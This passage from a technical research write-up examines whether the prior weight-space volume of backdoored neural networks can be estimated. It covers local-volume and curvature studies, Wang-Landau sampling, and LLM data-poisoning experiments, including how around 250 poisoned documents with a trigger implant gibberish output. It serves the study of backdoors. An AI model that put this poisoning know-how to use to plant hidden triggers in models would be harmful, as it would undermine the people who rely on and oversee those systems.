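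No similar limit applies to underestimates, so subtracting one estimate from another is risky. A ball with radius 2 along all 1,000 axes has a true factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301, and every direction gives exactly that value. The raw method would rank the ball 153 orders of magnitude above the ellipsoid, although the ellipsoid is actually 199 orders of magnitude larger. Planting a trigger could change a region's shape as well as its size, and the difference between two estimates would mix the two effects.

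EleutherAI found a possible sign of this problem in untrained networks. Teney and colleagues had reported that larger weights and additional layers make some kinds of random network compute more complex functions, so these networks should have smaller local volumes. EleutherAI varied the weight scale, the number of layers and the activation function, with 100 random seeds for each combination, and did not find this decrease. Either the estimates are too coarse to detect it, or local volume does not decrease with this kind of complexity.

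### Networks trained on wrong answers

Most of the evidence that unwanted behavior takes up less weight space comes from networks that generalize badly. Huang and colleagues produced them by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded any answer except the correct one on a separate set of images. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network and one trained with this term both classified every training image correctly, but the first had a test accuracy of 97.1% and the second 28.2%. The regions around the good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. Huang's group attributed this to the bad networks' class boundaries running very close to the training points, so that a small change in the weights moves some points to the wrong side.

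Scherlis and Belrose used the same kind of training for the poorly generalizing ConvNeXt network described earlier. Its local volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but the order reversed at around 30,000 steps and it ended smaller. Stopping both runs early would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about which network is more complex. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the extra term initially just slows learning, and that the volume falls below the normal network's only once the network starts to overfit.

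*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* added examples with fixed wrong labels to training sets of 6,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and measured volumes along 500 directions. Adding about 3% was enough to make the regions noticeably smaller, except in some CIFAR-10 runs with few mislabelled examples. The paper attributes these exceptions to low test accuracy and numerical error.

But on the image tasks, training on extra examples with correct labels also reduced the volume, even though it improved generalization. The experimenters trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured the volume around each network using its loss on the same small dataset. Mislabelled examples reduced the volume more than the same number of correctly labelled ones. A small volume can therefore mean that a network has learned more, and is not necessarily a sign of anything undesirable.

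On two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic, training sometimes found networks with smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data, though the differences were about as large as those between random seeds. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests this could happen because many small regions may together hold more volume than a few large ones. In modular arithmetic, the volume also fell steadily during a long training run in which test accuracy eventually rose sharply.

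The findings on wrong labels are fairly convincing despite the estimator's faults, because the differences are very large and the trends in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* persisted with a tenth as many directions and a cutoff ten times lower. But these findings, like the control with unrelated exceptions, do not measure a trigger rule, because the wrong answers share no pattern.

### What the cost has to include

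The linear classifier described earlier shows how much the estimate depends on the inputs used to measure behavior. With a trigger of strength 1 and a margin of 2, the backdoor requires a shift below −2, and B is 5.5 bits. A clean anchor with a shift of 0 and a backdoored anchor with a shift of −3 can have identical clean scores.

If the cost uses only clean images, it stays constant along the straight line between the two anchors, because the weights the trigger uses have no effect on clean scores. Both anchors then lie in the same region and have the same local volume. If the cost also covers stamped images and allows only tiny changes in any score, each region shrinks to a thin slice around its anchor. The difference between the two local volumes then depends on the Gaussian density at the anchor's shift.

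| Cost function | Extra bits for the backdoored region |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0 |
| Clean and stamped images, scores almost unchanged | 3.2, 6.5 or 11.5 for backdoored anchors with shifts of −2.1, −3 or −4 |
| Clean and stamped images, labels unchanged | 5.4 for every backdoored anchor |

Only the label-based cost gives a region that contains every shift below −2, so only its result is independent of the anchor. This result is slightly below B because B compares the backdoored classifiers with all classifiers that meet the clean standard, including the backdoored ones.

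In networks with hidden layers, a behavior may affect the local volume even when the volume is measured on inputs where the behavior does not appear. Scherlis and Belrose found that their badly generalizing network also had a smaller volume when they measured behavior on the ordinary training images, which both networks had learned. This offers some hope of detecting hidden behavior without knowing the trigger. But the size of the effect depends on how closely the parts of the network that produce the two behaviors are connected, and it is not an estimate of B.

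One disadvantage of a cost function based on labels alone is that it defines a larger and probably less regular region than KL divergence does, so straight lines from the anchor may miss more of it. Scherlis and Belrose preferred KL divergence partly because it gives compact regions that are more visible from the anchor.

### Curvature of networks with real triggers

Several groups have measured how sharply the loss curves around backdoored networks, which is related to volume. If the loss is quadratic, the region extends a distance of √(2ε/λ) along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, where ε is the cutoff on the increase in loss. An eigenvalue four times as large halves this distance and therefore the volume, which reduces the log volume by one bit.

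Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, report that backdoored networks end up in sharper minima than clean ones. In four attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the gap became clear once the networks had learned both the clean task and the trigger. Across eight attacks, the largest curvature eigenvalue was between 514 and 718. Their defense lowered it to between about 1 and 3 for the four best-known attacks and mostly removed the backdoors. Since the defense directly penalizes curvature, we can't tell from this decrease how much of the curvature came from the backdoor. They also prove that the upper bound on curvature is higher for a backdoored network, but a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a sharper minimum.

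The choice of images may also matter here. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) bases the same claim about sharper minima on the curvature on clean training images. *BackdoorBench* measured curvature separately on clean and triggered images and found that most backdoored networks were relatively flat on clean ones. On triggered images, the loss was even flatter for several triggers that are the same in every image, but often very sharp for triggers that vary from image to image. The plain patch of Gu and colleagues was an exception, with a very sharp loss even though it is the same in every image.

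Other results are also mixed. *CLIBE* (2024), a method for detecting backdoors in language models, alters a model's weights so that the model favors the target label. Ten backdoored models altered this way had flatter losses than ten clean ones. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025), poisoning a linear classifier of MNIST digits barely raised its largest eigenvalue with respect to the weights but raised the curvature with respect to the input much more. The paper also cites Hong and colleagues, who wrote backdoors directly into the weights and obtained eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller than those of backdoors installed through poisoned data.

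Hong's result is a good reason not to estimate a backdoor's prior mass from curvature. The curvature around a particular network depends on how someone installed the backdoor, which has no effect on the backdoor's prior mass. The largest eigenvalue is also a poor measure of volume, which depends on the product of all the eigenvalues. When Karim and colleagues reduced the largest eigenvalue from 574 to 2.8 for the plain patch attack, the region became about 14 times wider in that direction, a change of only 3.8 bits. Such networks have millions of other directions, and small changes in those could easily outweigh this.

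EleutherAI's tests come closer to measuring volume. Besides the comparison of misbehaving and well-behaved language models described earlier, EleutherAI computed a separate local volume for each input, expecting inputs that set off unusual behavior to have smaller volumes. Averaged over eight datasets, a random unusual input had a smaller volume than a random normal one in only 38% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. A method based on the networks' internal activations identified the unusual input in 76% of comparisons. The volumes therefore carried some information, but unusual inputs tended to have larger volumes, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

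### The local learning coefficient

Another quantity that sounds like a volume is the local learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose it as a measure of a network's complexity and estimate it for networks with up to 100 million weights. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is at most c above its lowest value. As c approaches zero,

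V(c) ∝ c^λ,

apart from logarithmic factors, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. It is n/2 if the loss curves upward in every direction and smaller if some directions are flat. Researchers estimate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to SGD so that the weights wander around the region instead of settling at one point.

The coefficient λ is a growth rate and leaves out the constant in front of c^λ. If one region has volume c^10 and another has 2^−20 × c^10, both have a coefficient of 10, although the second is about a million times smaller. A backdoor could therefore shrink the volume by 20 bits without changing the coefficient. If a backdoor raised the coefficient, the penalty would grow with the training set, because the posterior weight of a region falls roughly as N^−λ with N training examples. At 1,500 examples, raising λ by 1 reduces that weight by about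 10.6 bits.

### A valid comparison

An informative experiment would use a network small enough for guess and check to measure r independently. The researcher would train clean and backdoored networks from the same initial weights, with the same optimizer, number of steps and number of images. Since extra data can shrink a region whatever its labels, the clean networks should also train on stamped sevens labeled "seven". The two groups need similar clean accuracy, and the researcher should repeat the measurement at several points in training in case the group with the larger volume changes.

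Differences in weight size can also distort the result. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by three and dividing the next by three leaves its function unchanged but moves the anchor to a point with a different prior density. In a network with two weights, moving from (1, 1) to (3, 1/3) lowers a standard Gaussian density by a factor of 35, or 5.1 bits.

The comparison needs many seeds because training runs vary randomly. Suppose that local volumes vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 50 bits. With 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 16 bits, too large to confirm a difference of 19 bits. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to 5 bits. Even an exact difference would not predict which networks training produces if training also favors some regions for reasons other than their volume.

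The total prior mass of a behavior is the sum over all the separate regions that show it, and an estimate from one anchor covers only one of them. In the digit classifier, the 64 hidden units can be ordered in 64! ways, or about 10^89, and most of these orderings put the weights in a different region. This factor cancels if the clean and backdoored networks have the same number of distinct orderings, but they may not. For example, if a clean network leaves eight units unused, swapping them creates no new region, so a backdoored network that uses all eight differently would have 8! = 40,320 times as many regions of this kind. Comparing one anchor with another would then overstate B by 15.3 bits. There may also be an unknown number of entirely different ways to build the same backdoor.

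Local volume can still give an upper bound on B without subtracting two uncertain estimates. Suppose guess and check finds one clean-standard network in 500 draws, which is 9 bits, and the region around a backdoored anchor has an estimated prior mass of 60 bits. If every network in that region meets the definition of a backdoor, backdoored networks have at least that much prior mass in total, so B is at most about 51 bits. Allowing for a thousandfold overestimate of the region's mass, which has a probability of at most 0.1%, raises the limit to about 61 bits. Other backdoored regions, and any volume the random directions missed, could only lower the true value of B.

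## Sampling rare backdoored networks with density-of-states methods

Density-of-states methods can measure the fraction of networks that are backdoored even when it is far too small to find by guess and check, and they can sample beyond the region around one trained network. They change a network's weights in small random steps and estimate how much of weight space produces each level of trigger success. Researchers have used them to measure training and test accuracy across the weight space of networks with up to a million weights, but apparently not to measure responses to a trigger.

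### The Wang-Landau algorithm

Guess and check can replace rejected networks only by drawing new weights from scratch. Making small changes to an accepted network's weights takes less compute, since the altered copy is often accepted too. But a random walk through weight space visits regions in proportion to their prior mass, so unless it is modified, it almost never reaches rare networks.

Wang and Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, solved this problem for simulations of magnets in 2001. Their walk is less likely to enter a group of states the more common that group is. They grouped the states by energy, and the density of states g is the number of states at each energy. For neural networks, the groups are cells defined by measurements such as training accuracy and trigger success rate. The researcher sets g to 1 for every cell, starts from some network, and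 repeats these steps:

1. Change a few weights at random.
2. Compute the measurements for the changed network and find its cell.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old cell) / g(new cell)), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply g for the current cell by a factor f, and add one to that cell's count of visits.
5. Once the visits are spread evenly over the cells, reset the counts to zero and replace f with its square root.

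The factor f starts at e (about 2.718), so each visit initially raises ln g by 1. Each refinement halves this increase. Wang and Landau considered the visits evenly spread when every cell had at least 80% of the average number, and they stopped when a visit raised ln g by less than about 10^-8.

Suppose the current estimates of ln g are 12 for the cell of networks with a trigger success rate near 10% and 9 for the cell near 20%. The walk accepts every proposed move from the first cell to the second, but only e^-3, or about 5%, of the moves in the other direction. If the estimates are correct, this difference in acceptance rates exactly offsets the greater number of networks in the first cell, and the walk spends equal time in both. If the estimate for a cell is too low, the walk visits that cell too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

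The acceptance rule in step 3 assumes that all weight settings are equally probable, as they are when a coin flip sets each weight to +1 or −1. For weights with a Gaussian initialization distribution, the researcher can propose

w' = √(1 − s²) w + s z,

where z is a fresh draw from that distribution and s is a small number that sets the size of the step. If w follows the initialization distribution, so does w', and the acceptance rule can stay the same. The density g for a cell is then proportional to the prior mass of the networks in it.

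### Relative volumes and replica exchange

The algorithm determines g only up to an unknown constant factor, because multiplying every g by the same number changes none of the acceptance probabilities. This doesn't matter for the conditional backdoor fraction. If T is the trigger success rate and t the threshold, then among networks that meet the clean standard

r = Σ g(T ≥ t) / Σ g(T),

and the constant cancels. The absolute prior mass requires one more fact. For N binary weights, for example, the densities of all the cells must add up to 2^N, but using this fact requires a walk that covers every cell, including the networks that fail the clean standard.

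A single walk can take very long to cross a wide range of cells. Replica exchange divides the range into overlapping windows and runs a separate walk in each, rejecting any move that would leave the window. From time to time, two neighboring walks propose to trade networks. If walk 1 has a network in cell x and walk 2 has one in cell y, and both cells lie in the overlap, they trade with probability

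min(1, g₁(x) g₂(y) / [g₁(y) g₂(x)]),

where g₁ and g₂ are their separate estimates. Trading lets a network that is stuck in one window escape through another. *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling* (2013) introduced this combination and explains that the trades do not bias the estimates. It also warns about an earlier way of running many walks in parallel, in which correlations between the walks led to systematic underestimates of the density in regions that are hard to reach. Backdoored networks may well be in such regions. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable replica-exchange framework for Wang-Landau sampling*, later reported large gains in speed without loss of accuracy in simulations of magnets, of molecules that assemble themselves, and of molecules that stick to surfaces.

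The curve of ln g in each window has its own unknown constant, so the researcher has to shift the curves up or down until they agree where they overlap. The errors in these shifts add up. With ten windows and an independent error of 0.5 natural-log units in each of the nine joins, the difference in ln g between the two ends would be off by about 1.5 units, or 2.2 bits.

### Measurements of training and test accuracy

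Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, applied the Wang-Landau algorithm to networks with binary weights and at most one hidden layer. They note that even a perceptron with 100 binary weights has 2^100 settings, which would take more than 10^13 years to list at one per nanosecond. They measured only the number of errors on the training data. When the data formed two well-separated clouds of points, most perceptrons labelled nearly all the points correctly or nearly all incorrectly, so the distribution of errors had two peaks. Swapping the labels of some points moved both peaks toward 50% errors. Mislabelled examples therefore reduced the fraction of weight settings that made very few errors. However, training error alone can't show how a network responds to new images or to a trigger.

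Pakman and colleagues measured training and test accuracy together, which makes their work the best model for a backdoor measurement. Their three networks had 75,958, 76,282 and 151,862 binary weights and sorted images of either digits from MNIST or clothing from Fashion-MNIST into ten classes. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images. They flipped between three and nine weights at each step, choosing the number so that the walk accepted about 40% of the changes. They recorded the density of networks at each combination of training errors, from zero to five, and test accuracy, in steps of 0.1 percentage points.

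Among networks with no training errors, the density peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a random network that fits the training data almost certainly has a test accuracy close to that value. The table compares this accuracy with the results of gradient training for the smallest network. Gradient descent uses all the training images at every step, while SGD uses small batches.

| Images | Training set size | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
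|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, gradient training's advantage shrank mostly between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it grew in four of the twelve comparisons, which covered three networks, two image collections and two training methods. At 600 images, random networks were between 5 and 14 percentage points less accurate than trained ones. The trend supports a weak form of the volume hypothesis, in which prior mass matters more as the data rule out more functions, but training did not produce typical random solutions in any of these experiments.

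The peak also became narrower as the training set grew. The wider network was more accurate under random sampling in nearly every case, whereas Peleg and Hein found no benefit from width with guess and check. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and datasets.

Measurement runs with 300 or 600 training images each took 274 to 645 hours on four or six GPUs, one for each walk. Each walk made 412 million to 969 million steps, and every step required testing a changed network on the full training and test sets.

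In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; journal version 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about random solutions. They studied networks with up to 1,005,001 continuous weights, combining the Wang-Landau approach with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as the positions of atoms and moves them along the slope of an energy. This is much more efficient than taking random steps when there are many weights. At low training loss, the kinds of networks that take up the most weight space generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000 units.

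Pakman and colleagues suggest that this work disagrees with Peleg and Hein's results because it used larger training sets. That is plausible, but the prior also differs, since Yang and colleagues measured volume within a bounded range of weights rather than prior mass under the usual initialization distribution. The effect of width is also a reason to measure r at several widths.

### A joint measurement for backdoors

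To adapt the method to backdoors, a researcher would replace test accuracy with the trigger success rate. The walk starts from a network that meets the clean standard, which ordinary training can produce, and rejects every change that violates that standard. The cells are ranges of trigger success, from no stamped sevens labelled "one" to all of them. The researcher then adds up g over the cells above the success threshold and divides by the total over all cells.

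The table shows how this would work with invented numbers.

| Trigger success rate | Estimated ln g | B if the threshold is the bottom of this range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 300 | 0 bits |
| 20–40% | 288 | 17 bits |
| 40–60% | 273 | 39 bits |
| 60–80% | 261 | 56 bits |
| 80–90% | 252 | 66 bits |
| 90–100% | 254 | 66 bits |

Nearly all clean-standard networks are in the first row. With a threshold of 90%, the gap in log density is 300 − 254 = 46 natural-log units, so

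r = e^-46 ≈ 10^-20, and B = 46 / ln 2 ≈ 66 bits.

Counting could not confirm this number, because examining a billion clean-standard networks every second would turn up one backdoored network about every 3,000 years. The walk can measure such a small fraction because it only has to compare neighboring cells, rather than find a backdoored network in one step. The ratios between neighbors multiply to give r. Narrower ranges than those in the table would make each ratio easier to estimate.

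One run gives B at every threshold, so it also shows how the density changes with success rate. In this example, the density falls steadily up to a success rate of 90% and then rises to a second peak near 100%. If the flips were unrelated coincidences, flipping more sevens would always be less probable, and there would be no second peak. The peak would suggest that some networks respond to the patch itself and flip nearly all the stamped sevens together.

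A disadvantage of Wang-Landau sampling is that each new patch, target or control needs its own run, because the walk concentrates on networks that respond to one particular patch. Guess and check can test many patches on the same networks. At several hundred hours per run, a study with ten patches and a control for each would take thousands of hours, though runs may be shorter for the digit classifier, which is smaller than Pakman and colleagues' networks and needs far fewer test images.

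### Checking the estimate

The first test of the program should be a problem with a known answer. For the seven-switch perceptron with uniform weights, the exact backdoor fraction is 1/10,080, so the log density should show a gap of 9.2 natural-log units. Wang and Landau tested their algorithm this way on a 32 by 32 magnet model with known exact counts. The average error in ln g was 0.035%, or about a quarter of a natural-log unit where the density is highest.

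*Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) similarly measured the density at each level of loss for a network with nine weights and biases that computes "exclusive or", a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple random sampling was enough, and a method based on Wang-Landau confirmed the result. The density had peaks at the losses that correspond to getting zero, one, two, three or all four cases wrong, with very few networks in between. The smaller gaps between peaks gradually disappeared as the number of hidden units rose to 18. If intermediate levels of trigger success are very rare, a backdoor measurement could have similar gaps, which would slow the walk.

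On real digits, counting can still check part of the curve. In the invented example, about one clean-standard network in 160,000 has a trigger success rate above 20%. Drawing about 16 million clean-standard networks by guess and check would yield about 100 of these, enough to test the first step of the curve to within 10%. That wouldn't verify the remaining 49 bits, but it would detect errors in the acceptance rule or the initialization distribution.

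The spread between independent runs measures the noise in the estimate. If five runs gave gaps of 44, 45, 46, 47 and 48 natural-log units, their average would have a standard error of 0.7 units, or about one bit. Pakman and colleagues plotted four independent runs for one of their networks. Runs can also agree on a wrong answer if they all reduce f too early, because later visits then change ln g too little to correct early mistakes. *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* proposes a schedule in which the increase in ln g eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to elapsed time, instead of halving whenever the visits are evenly spread.

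The walk must also cover the full range of trigger success, because r compares the most common networks with the rare ones above the threshold. Pakman and colleagues needed only to locate a peak, so they could limit the range of test accuracy to about ten percentage points around it. If the walk in the invented example started at a success rate of 20%, it would miss the first row of the table, and B would appear to be 49 bits instead of 66.

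Separated regions are harder to detect, because a walk can visit every cell equally often and still miss most of the networks in one of them. Binary weights make this more likely. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a "golf course" landscape in which typical solutions are isolated points, far from one another, and Monte Carlo walks get trapped before they reach any. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), training algorithms for the binary perceptron tend to find solutions that are not isolated, although isolated ones are much more numerous. In that case, a walk could miss most of the volume, and even a correct measurement of the volume would be of little use for predicting which solutions training finds.

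Larger networks may be easier to sample. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, found that the low-error region of networks with one hidden layer is spiky when the network can barely fit its data, but flat, extended and easy to sample when the network has many more weights than it needs. The digit classifier has 50,240 weights for 1,500 training images, so its low-error region is probably easy to sample, at least for the clean task. The researcher can test whether sampling works by starting some walks from clean networks and others from networks trained on poisoned data. The estimate is unreliable if the two sets of walks give different densities, or if few networks travel from one end of the range to the other and back.

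As with guess and check, fitting the training images is too weak a clean standard. In Pakman and colleagues' work, a typical random network that fitted all 600 training digits misread a quarter of new ones. One solution is to include separate clean test images in the standard that the walk enforces. Another is to measure clean test accuracy as well as training accuracy and trigger success, which would show how B changes as the standard rises. But 100 levels of test accuracy and 25 levels of trigger success make 2,500 cells for each level of training accuracy, and the walk has to visit all of them evenly. Enforcing the standard and repeating the run at two or three levels of it would take less computation.

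### Thermodynamic integration

Another way to estimate r is to impose the trigger condition gradually. Let C be the number of stamped sevens that a network fails to label "one". Give each clean-standard network a weight of e^(−βC), and let Z(β) be the average weight under the prior. At β = 0, every network has a weight of 1, so Z is 1. As β increases, networks that disobey the trigger count for less and less, and Z approaches the fraction with no failures, which is r for a threshold of 100%. The slope of ln Z is minus the average number of failures at that β, so

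−ln r = ∫ ⟨C⟩_β dβ, from β = 0 to infinity.

The researcher samples networks at a series of values of β, computes the average number of failures at each, and integrates that average over β. *Targeting Bayes factors with direct-path non-equilibrium thermodynamic integration* (2017) derives the same kind of identity for the path from a prior to a Bayesian posterior.

*Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (Baldock and Marzari, 2019) uses thermodynamic integration to compare a network with one hidden layer and a network with three, on 500 digits. Both have more than 10,000 weights. The method starts from one trained network, fits a quadratic bowl to the loss around it, and moves from the bowl to the real loss through 100 intermediate distributions. It assumes that one region contains nearly all of the posterior, but unlike the volume estimates from a single anchor, it makes no assumption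 about that region's shape.

Across 28 repetitions, the results had a standard deviation of 13 natural-log units (about 19 bits) for the shallow network and 173 (about 250 bits) for the deep one. Errors of that size would hide most plausible values of B if a researcher measured clean and backdoored networks separately and subtracted the results. The path that starts from clean-standard networks and adds only the trigger condition avoids this subtraction and doesn't need a quadratic bowl.

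How well the method works depends on whether stamped sevens flip separately or together. If each of 250 sevens flips like an independent coin, the average number of failures starts at 125 and falls smoothly as β increases. The area under the curve is 250 × ln 2 = 173 natural-log units, which matches the earlier estimate of 250 bits. If instead a network flips either all of the sevens or none, and r is e^-46, the average stays near 250 until β reaches 46/250, about 0.18, and then drops almost to zero. If the sampler is slow to find the backdoored networks and the drop appears only at β = 0.3, the estimate of B will be about 42 bits too high.

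Physicists call such a sudden change a first-order phase transition. Baldock and Marzari saw none when they gradually imposed the ordinary digit task, and they note that a sharp transition would require more specialized sampling methods. Wang-Landau is better suited to this case because it visits rare intermediate cells as often as common ones. In one of Wang and Landau's magnet models, the walk crossed between two common states even though the states separating them were about a billion times less probable. Wang-Landau would still need some networks with intermediate trigger success, or steps large enough to jump over the gap.

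## Testing the estimate against training on poisoned data

Let B be the negative log of the probability that a working network has a given backdoor by chance. If training behaved like Bayesian sampling, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs would be proportional to B, so about ten examples could install a backdoor that one working network in 10^20 has by chance. Experiments on language models partly fit this prediction, because the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data. However, that number does depend on the learning rate and the order of the data, neither of which affects a Bayesian posterior. Nobody appears to have measured B for a set of triggers and then compared it with the results of training on poisoned data.

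### From bits to poisoned examples

Suppose that the clean images have narrowed the candidates to networks that meet the clean standard, and that an attacker then adds k stamped sevens labelled "one". A network can obey the trigger, which takes B bits however many poisoned examples there are. It can ignore the poisoned examples and get them all wrong, at a penalty of e bits each. Or it can memorize them as separate exceptions, which takes b bits each. Obeying the trigger becomes the most probable option once B is smaller than both ke and kb, which happens near

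k = B / min(e, b).

The penalty e depends on how much the training objective tolerates mistakes. Guess and check with a zero-error rule rejects every network that gets a poisoned example wrong, so e is infinite. Ordinary objectives tolerate some mistakes. If networks give 99% probability to their top label, a network that responds to the trigger gives the label "one" 99 times as much probability as a network that ignores it, so e is log₂ 99 = 6.6 bits. The control with unrelated exceptions measures b. If one network in a million gives the label "one" to a seven with its own random patch, b is about 20 bits.

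For the invented 66-bit backdoor in the density-of-states example, these values give k = 66 / 6.6 = 10. The odds change abruptly around that number. With nine poisoned examples, a network that ignores them is 99 times as probable as a backdoored one. With ten, the two are equally probable, and with eleven, the backdoored network is 99 times as probable. Memorization hardly matters here because memorizing ten examples would take 200 bits, far more than the backdoor's 66.

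A very low prior probability is therefore compatible with learning from few examples.

| B | Share of clean-standard networks that obey the trigger | Poisoned examples needed at 6.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 19 bits | 1 in 520,000 | 3 |
| 66 bits | 1 in 7 × 10^19 | 10 |
| 250 bits | 1 in 2 × 10^75 | 38 |
| 1,568 bits | 1 in 10^472 | 238 |

Buzaglo and colleagues' formula gave much larger numbers of examples, such as 242 for 19 bits, because it guarantees a high trigger success rate in the worst case. The simple formula above can be too optimistic because it leaves out networks that respond to the trigger only some of the time. In the invented guess-and-check example, B was 9 bits, but networks that label half of the stamped sevens "one" needed only 3.3 bits, plus one bit for each poisoned example they fit by chance. These networks outnumbered the backdoored ones until there were about six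 poisoned examples.

The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula, because backdoored and clean networks fit the clean data equally well. But B may change as the clean dataset grows, since fewer networks fit a larger dataset. Suppose every additional 1,000 clean images eliminated half of the backdoored networks but none of the others. B would rise by one bit per 1,000 images, and with 100,000 more images an attacker would need about 15 more poisoned examples. The penalty e may change too. If more clean data made networks 99.99% confident instead of 99%, e would rise to 13.3 bits and the attacker would need five examples instead of ten. The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only if the ratio of B to min(e, b) stays constant.

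### Poisoned documents in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of how this number changes with scale. They trained 72 language models from random weights, with sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount.

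Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

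Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to reach a trigger success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula in which the required number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to it. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

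These results suggest that B / min(e, b) is fairly stable as clean data grow, as the Bayesian account requires. They don't show that B itself is stable. In most comparisons between the 72 models trained from random weights, the model grew along with the data, and a larger model might have a different B and a different e that offset each other. Among these models, only the runs with half and double the usual text changed the amount of data at a fixed model size, and they covered a fourfold range. The fine-tuning runs covered a hundredfold range with a single model, but they started from pretrained weights and so have a different prior.

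The backdoors were also simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior requires more documents. If the Bayesian account is right, the number of documents required should grow in proportion to B. The backdoors did not survive all further training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the trigger success rate to below 30%.

### Why a volume estimate could miss the backdoor

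Assuming a value for e, we can use the same experiment to put a rough upper limit on B. If each poisoned document carried 300 bits of evidence for the trigger rule, B would be at most about 75,000 bits on the Bayesian account, since 250 documents were enough. That is 0.006% of the 1.2 billion bits that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia 31M, a model much smaller than any of the poisoned ones. Raising the cutoff for changes in behavior by about a third of one percent would shift their estimate by 75,000 bits, so subtracting one such estimate from another could not reveal a backdoor of this size.

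The figure of 300 bits is a guess, but a researcher could measure the real one by comparing the losses of a clean and a backdoored model on new poisoned documents. No model can predict randomly chosen tokens, so with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, each takes at least 17.6 bits to encode, even for a model trained on the trigger. The backdoored model saves only the additional bits that a clean model needs because it assigns most of its probability to normal text. The clean model would probably need most of those additional bits for the first few random tokens, before the context made clear that more gibberish would follow. Thirty tokens at ten additional bits each would give 300 bits.

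### Whether SGD follows the posterior

The calculation from B to k assumes that SGD finds each function about as often as Bayesian sampling does. Mingard and colleagues tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to classify 10,000 digits as odd or even. They trained it a million times from new random weights, stopped each run once the network classified all the training images correctly, and recorded how it labelled 100 test images. They then drew a million labellings from the Gaussian process approximation to the posterior.

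Of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings, 913 appeared in both samples. These made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. For the most common labellings, the two frequencies usually differed by less than a factor of ten. A factor of ten is 3.3 bits, half of the 6.6 bits that each poisoned example accounts for. If SGD followed the posterior this closely on poisoned data, B would therefore predict the required number of poisoned examples almost exactly.

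The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. Labellings found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the results of gradient training. The trained networks got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for Bayesian sampling. Mingard and colleagues explain that the posterior favors simple functions less strongly when many labels are wrong, so other influences on training can have more effect. Ten poisoned examples among 1,500 images would disturb the training data far less, and they share a pattern, but the case with wrong labels is still the more relevant one here. Pakman and colleagues also found clear gaps between random and trained networks even with correct labels.

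Scherlis and Belrose give an equation that separates the effect of prior mass from everything else training does. Let T be the region of weight space where networks fit all the training data by obeying the trigger, and M the region where they fit it by memorizing the poisoned examples. Then

log₂ [P(T) / P(M)] = log₂ [μ₀(T) / μ₀(M)] + log₂ [d(T) / d(M)].

P is the probability that training ends in a region, μ₀ is the region's prior mass, and d is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. The first term on the right is the volume ratio and the second is the density ratio. Before training, d is 1 everywhere, so the second term is zero. It stays zero if training samples from the posterior. In a weaker version of the volume hypothesis, it only has to stay smaller than the first term. Scherlis and Belrose apply the equation only to regions with low training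 loss, because any good optimizer moves away from high loss. The equation therefore doesn't cover networks that ignore the poisoned examples.

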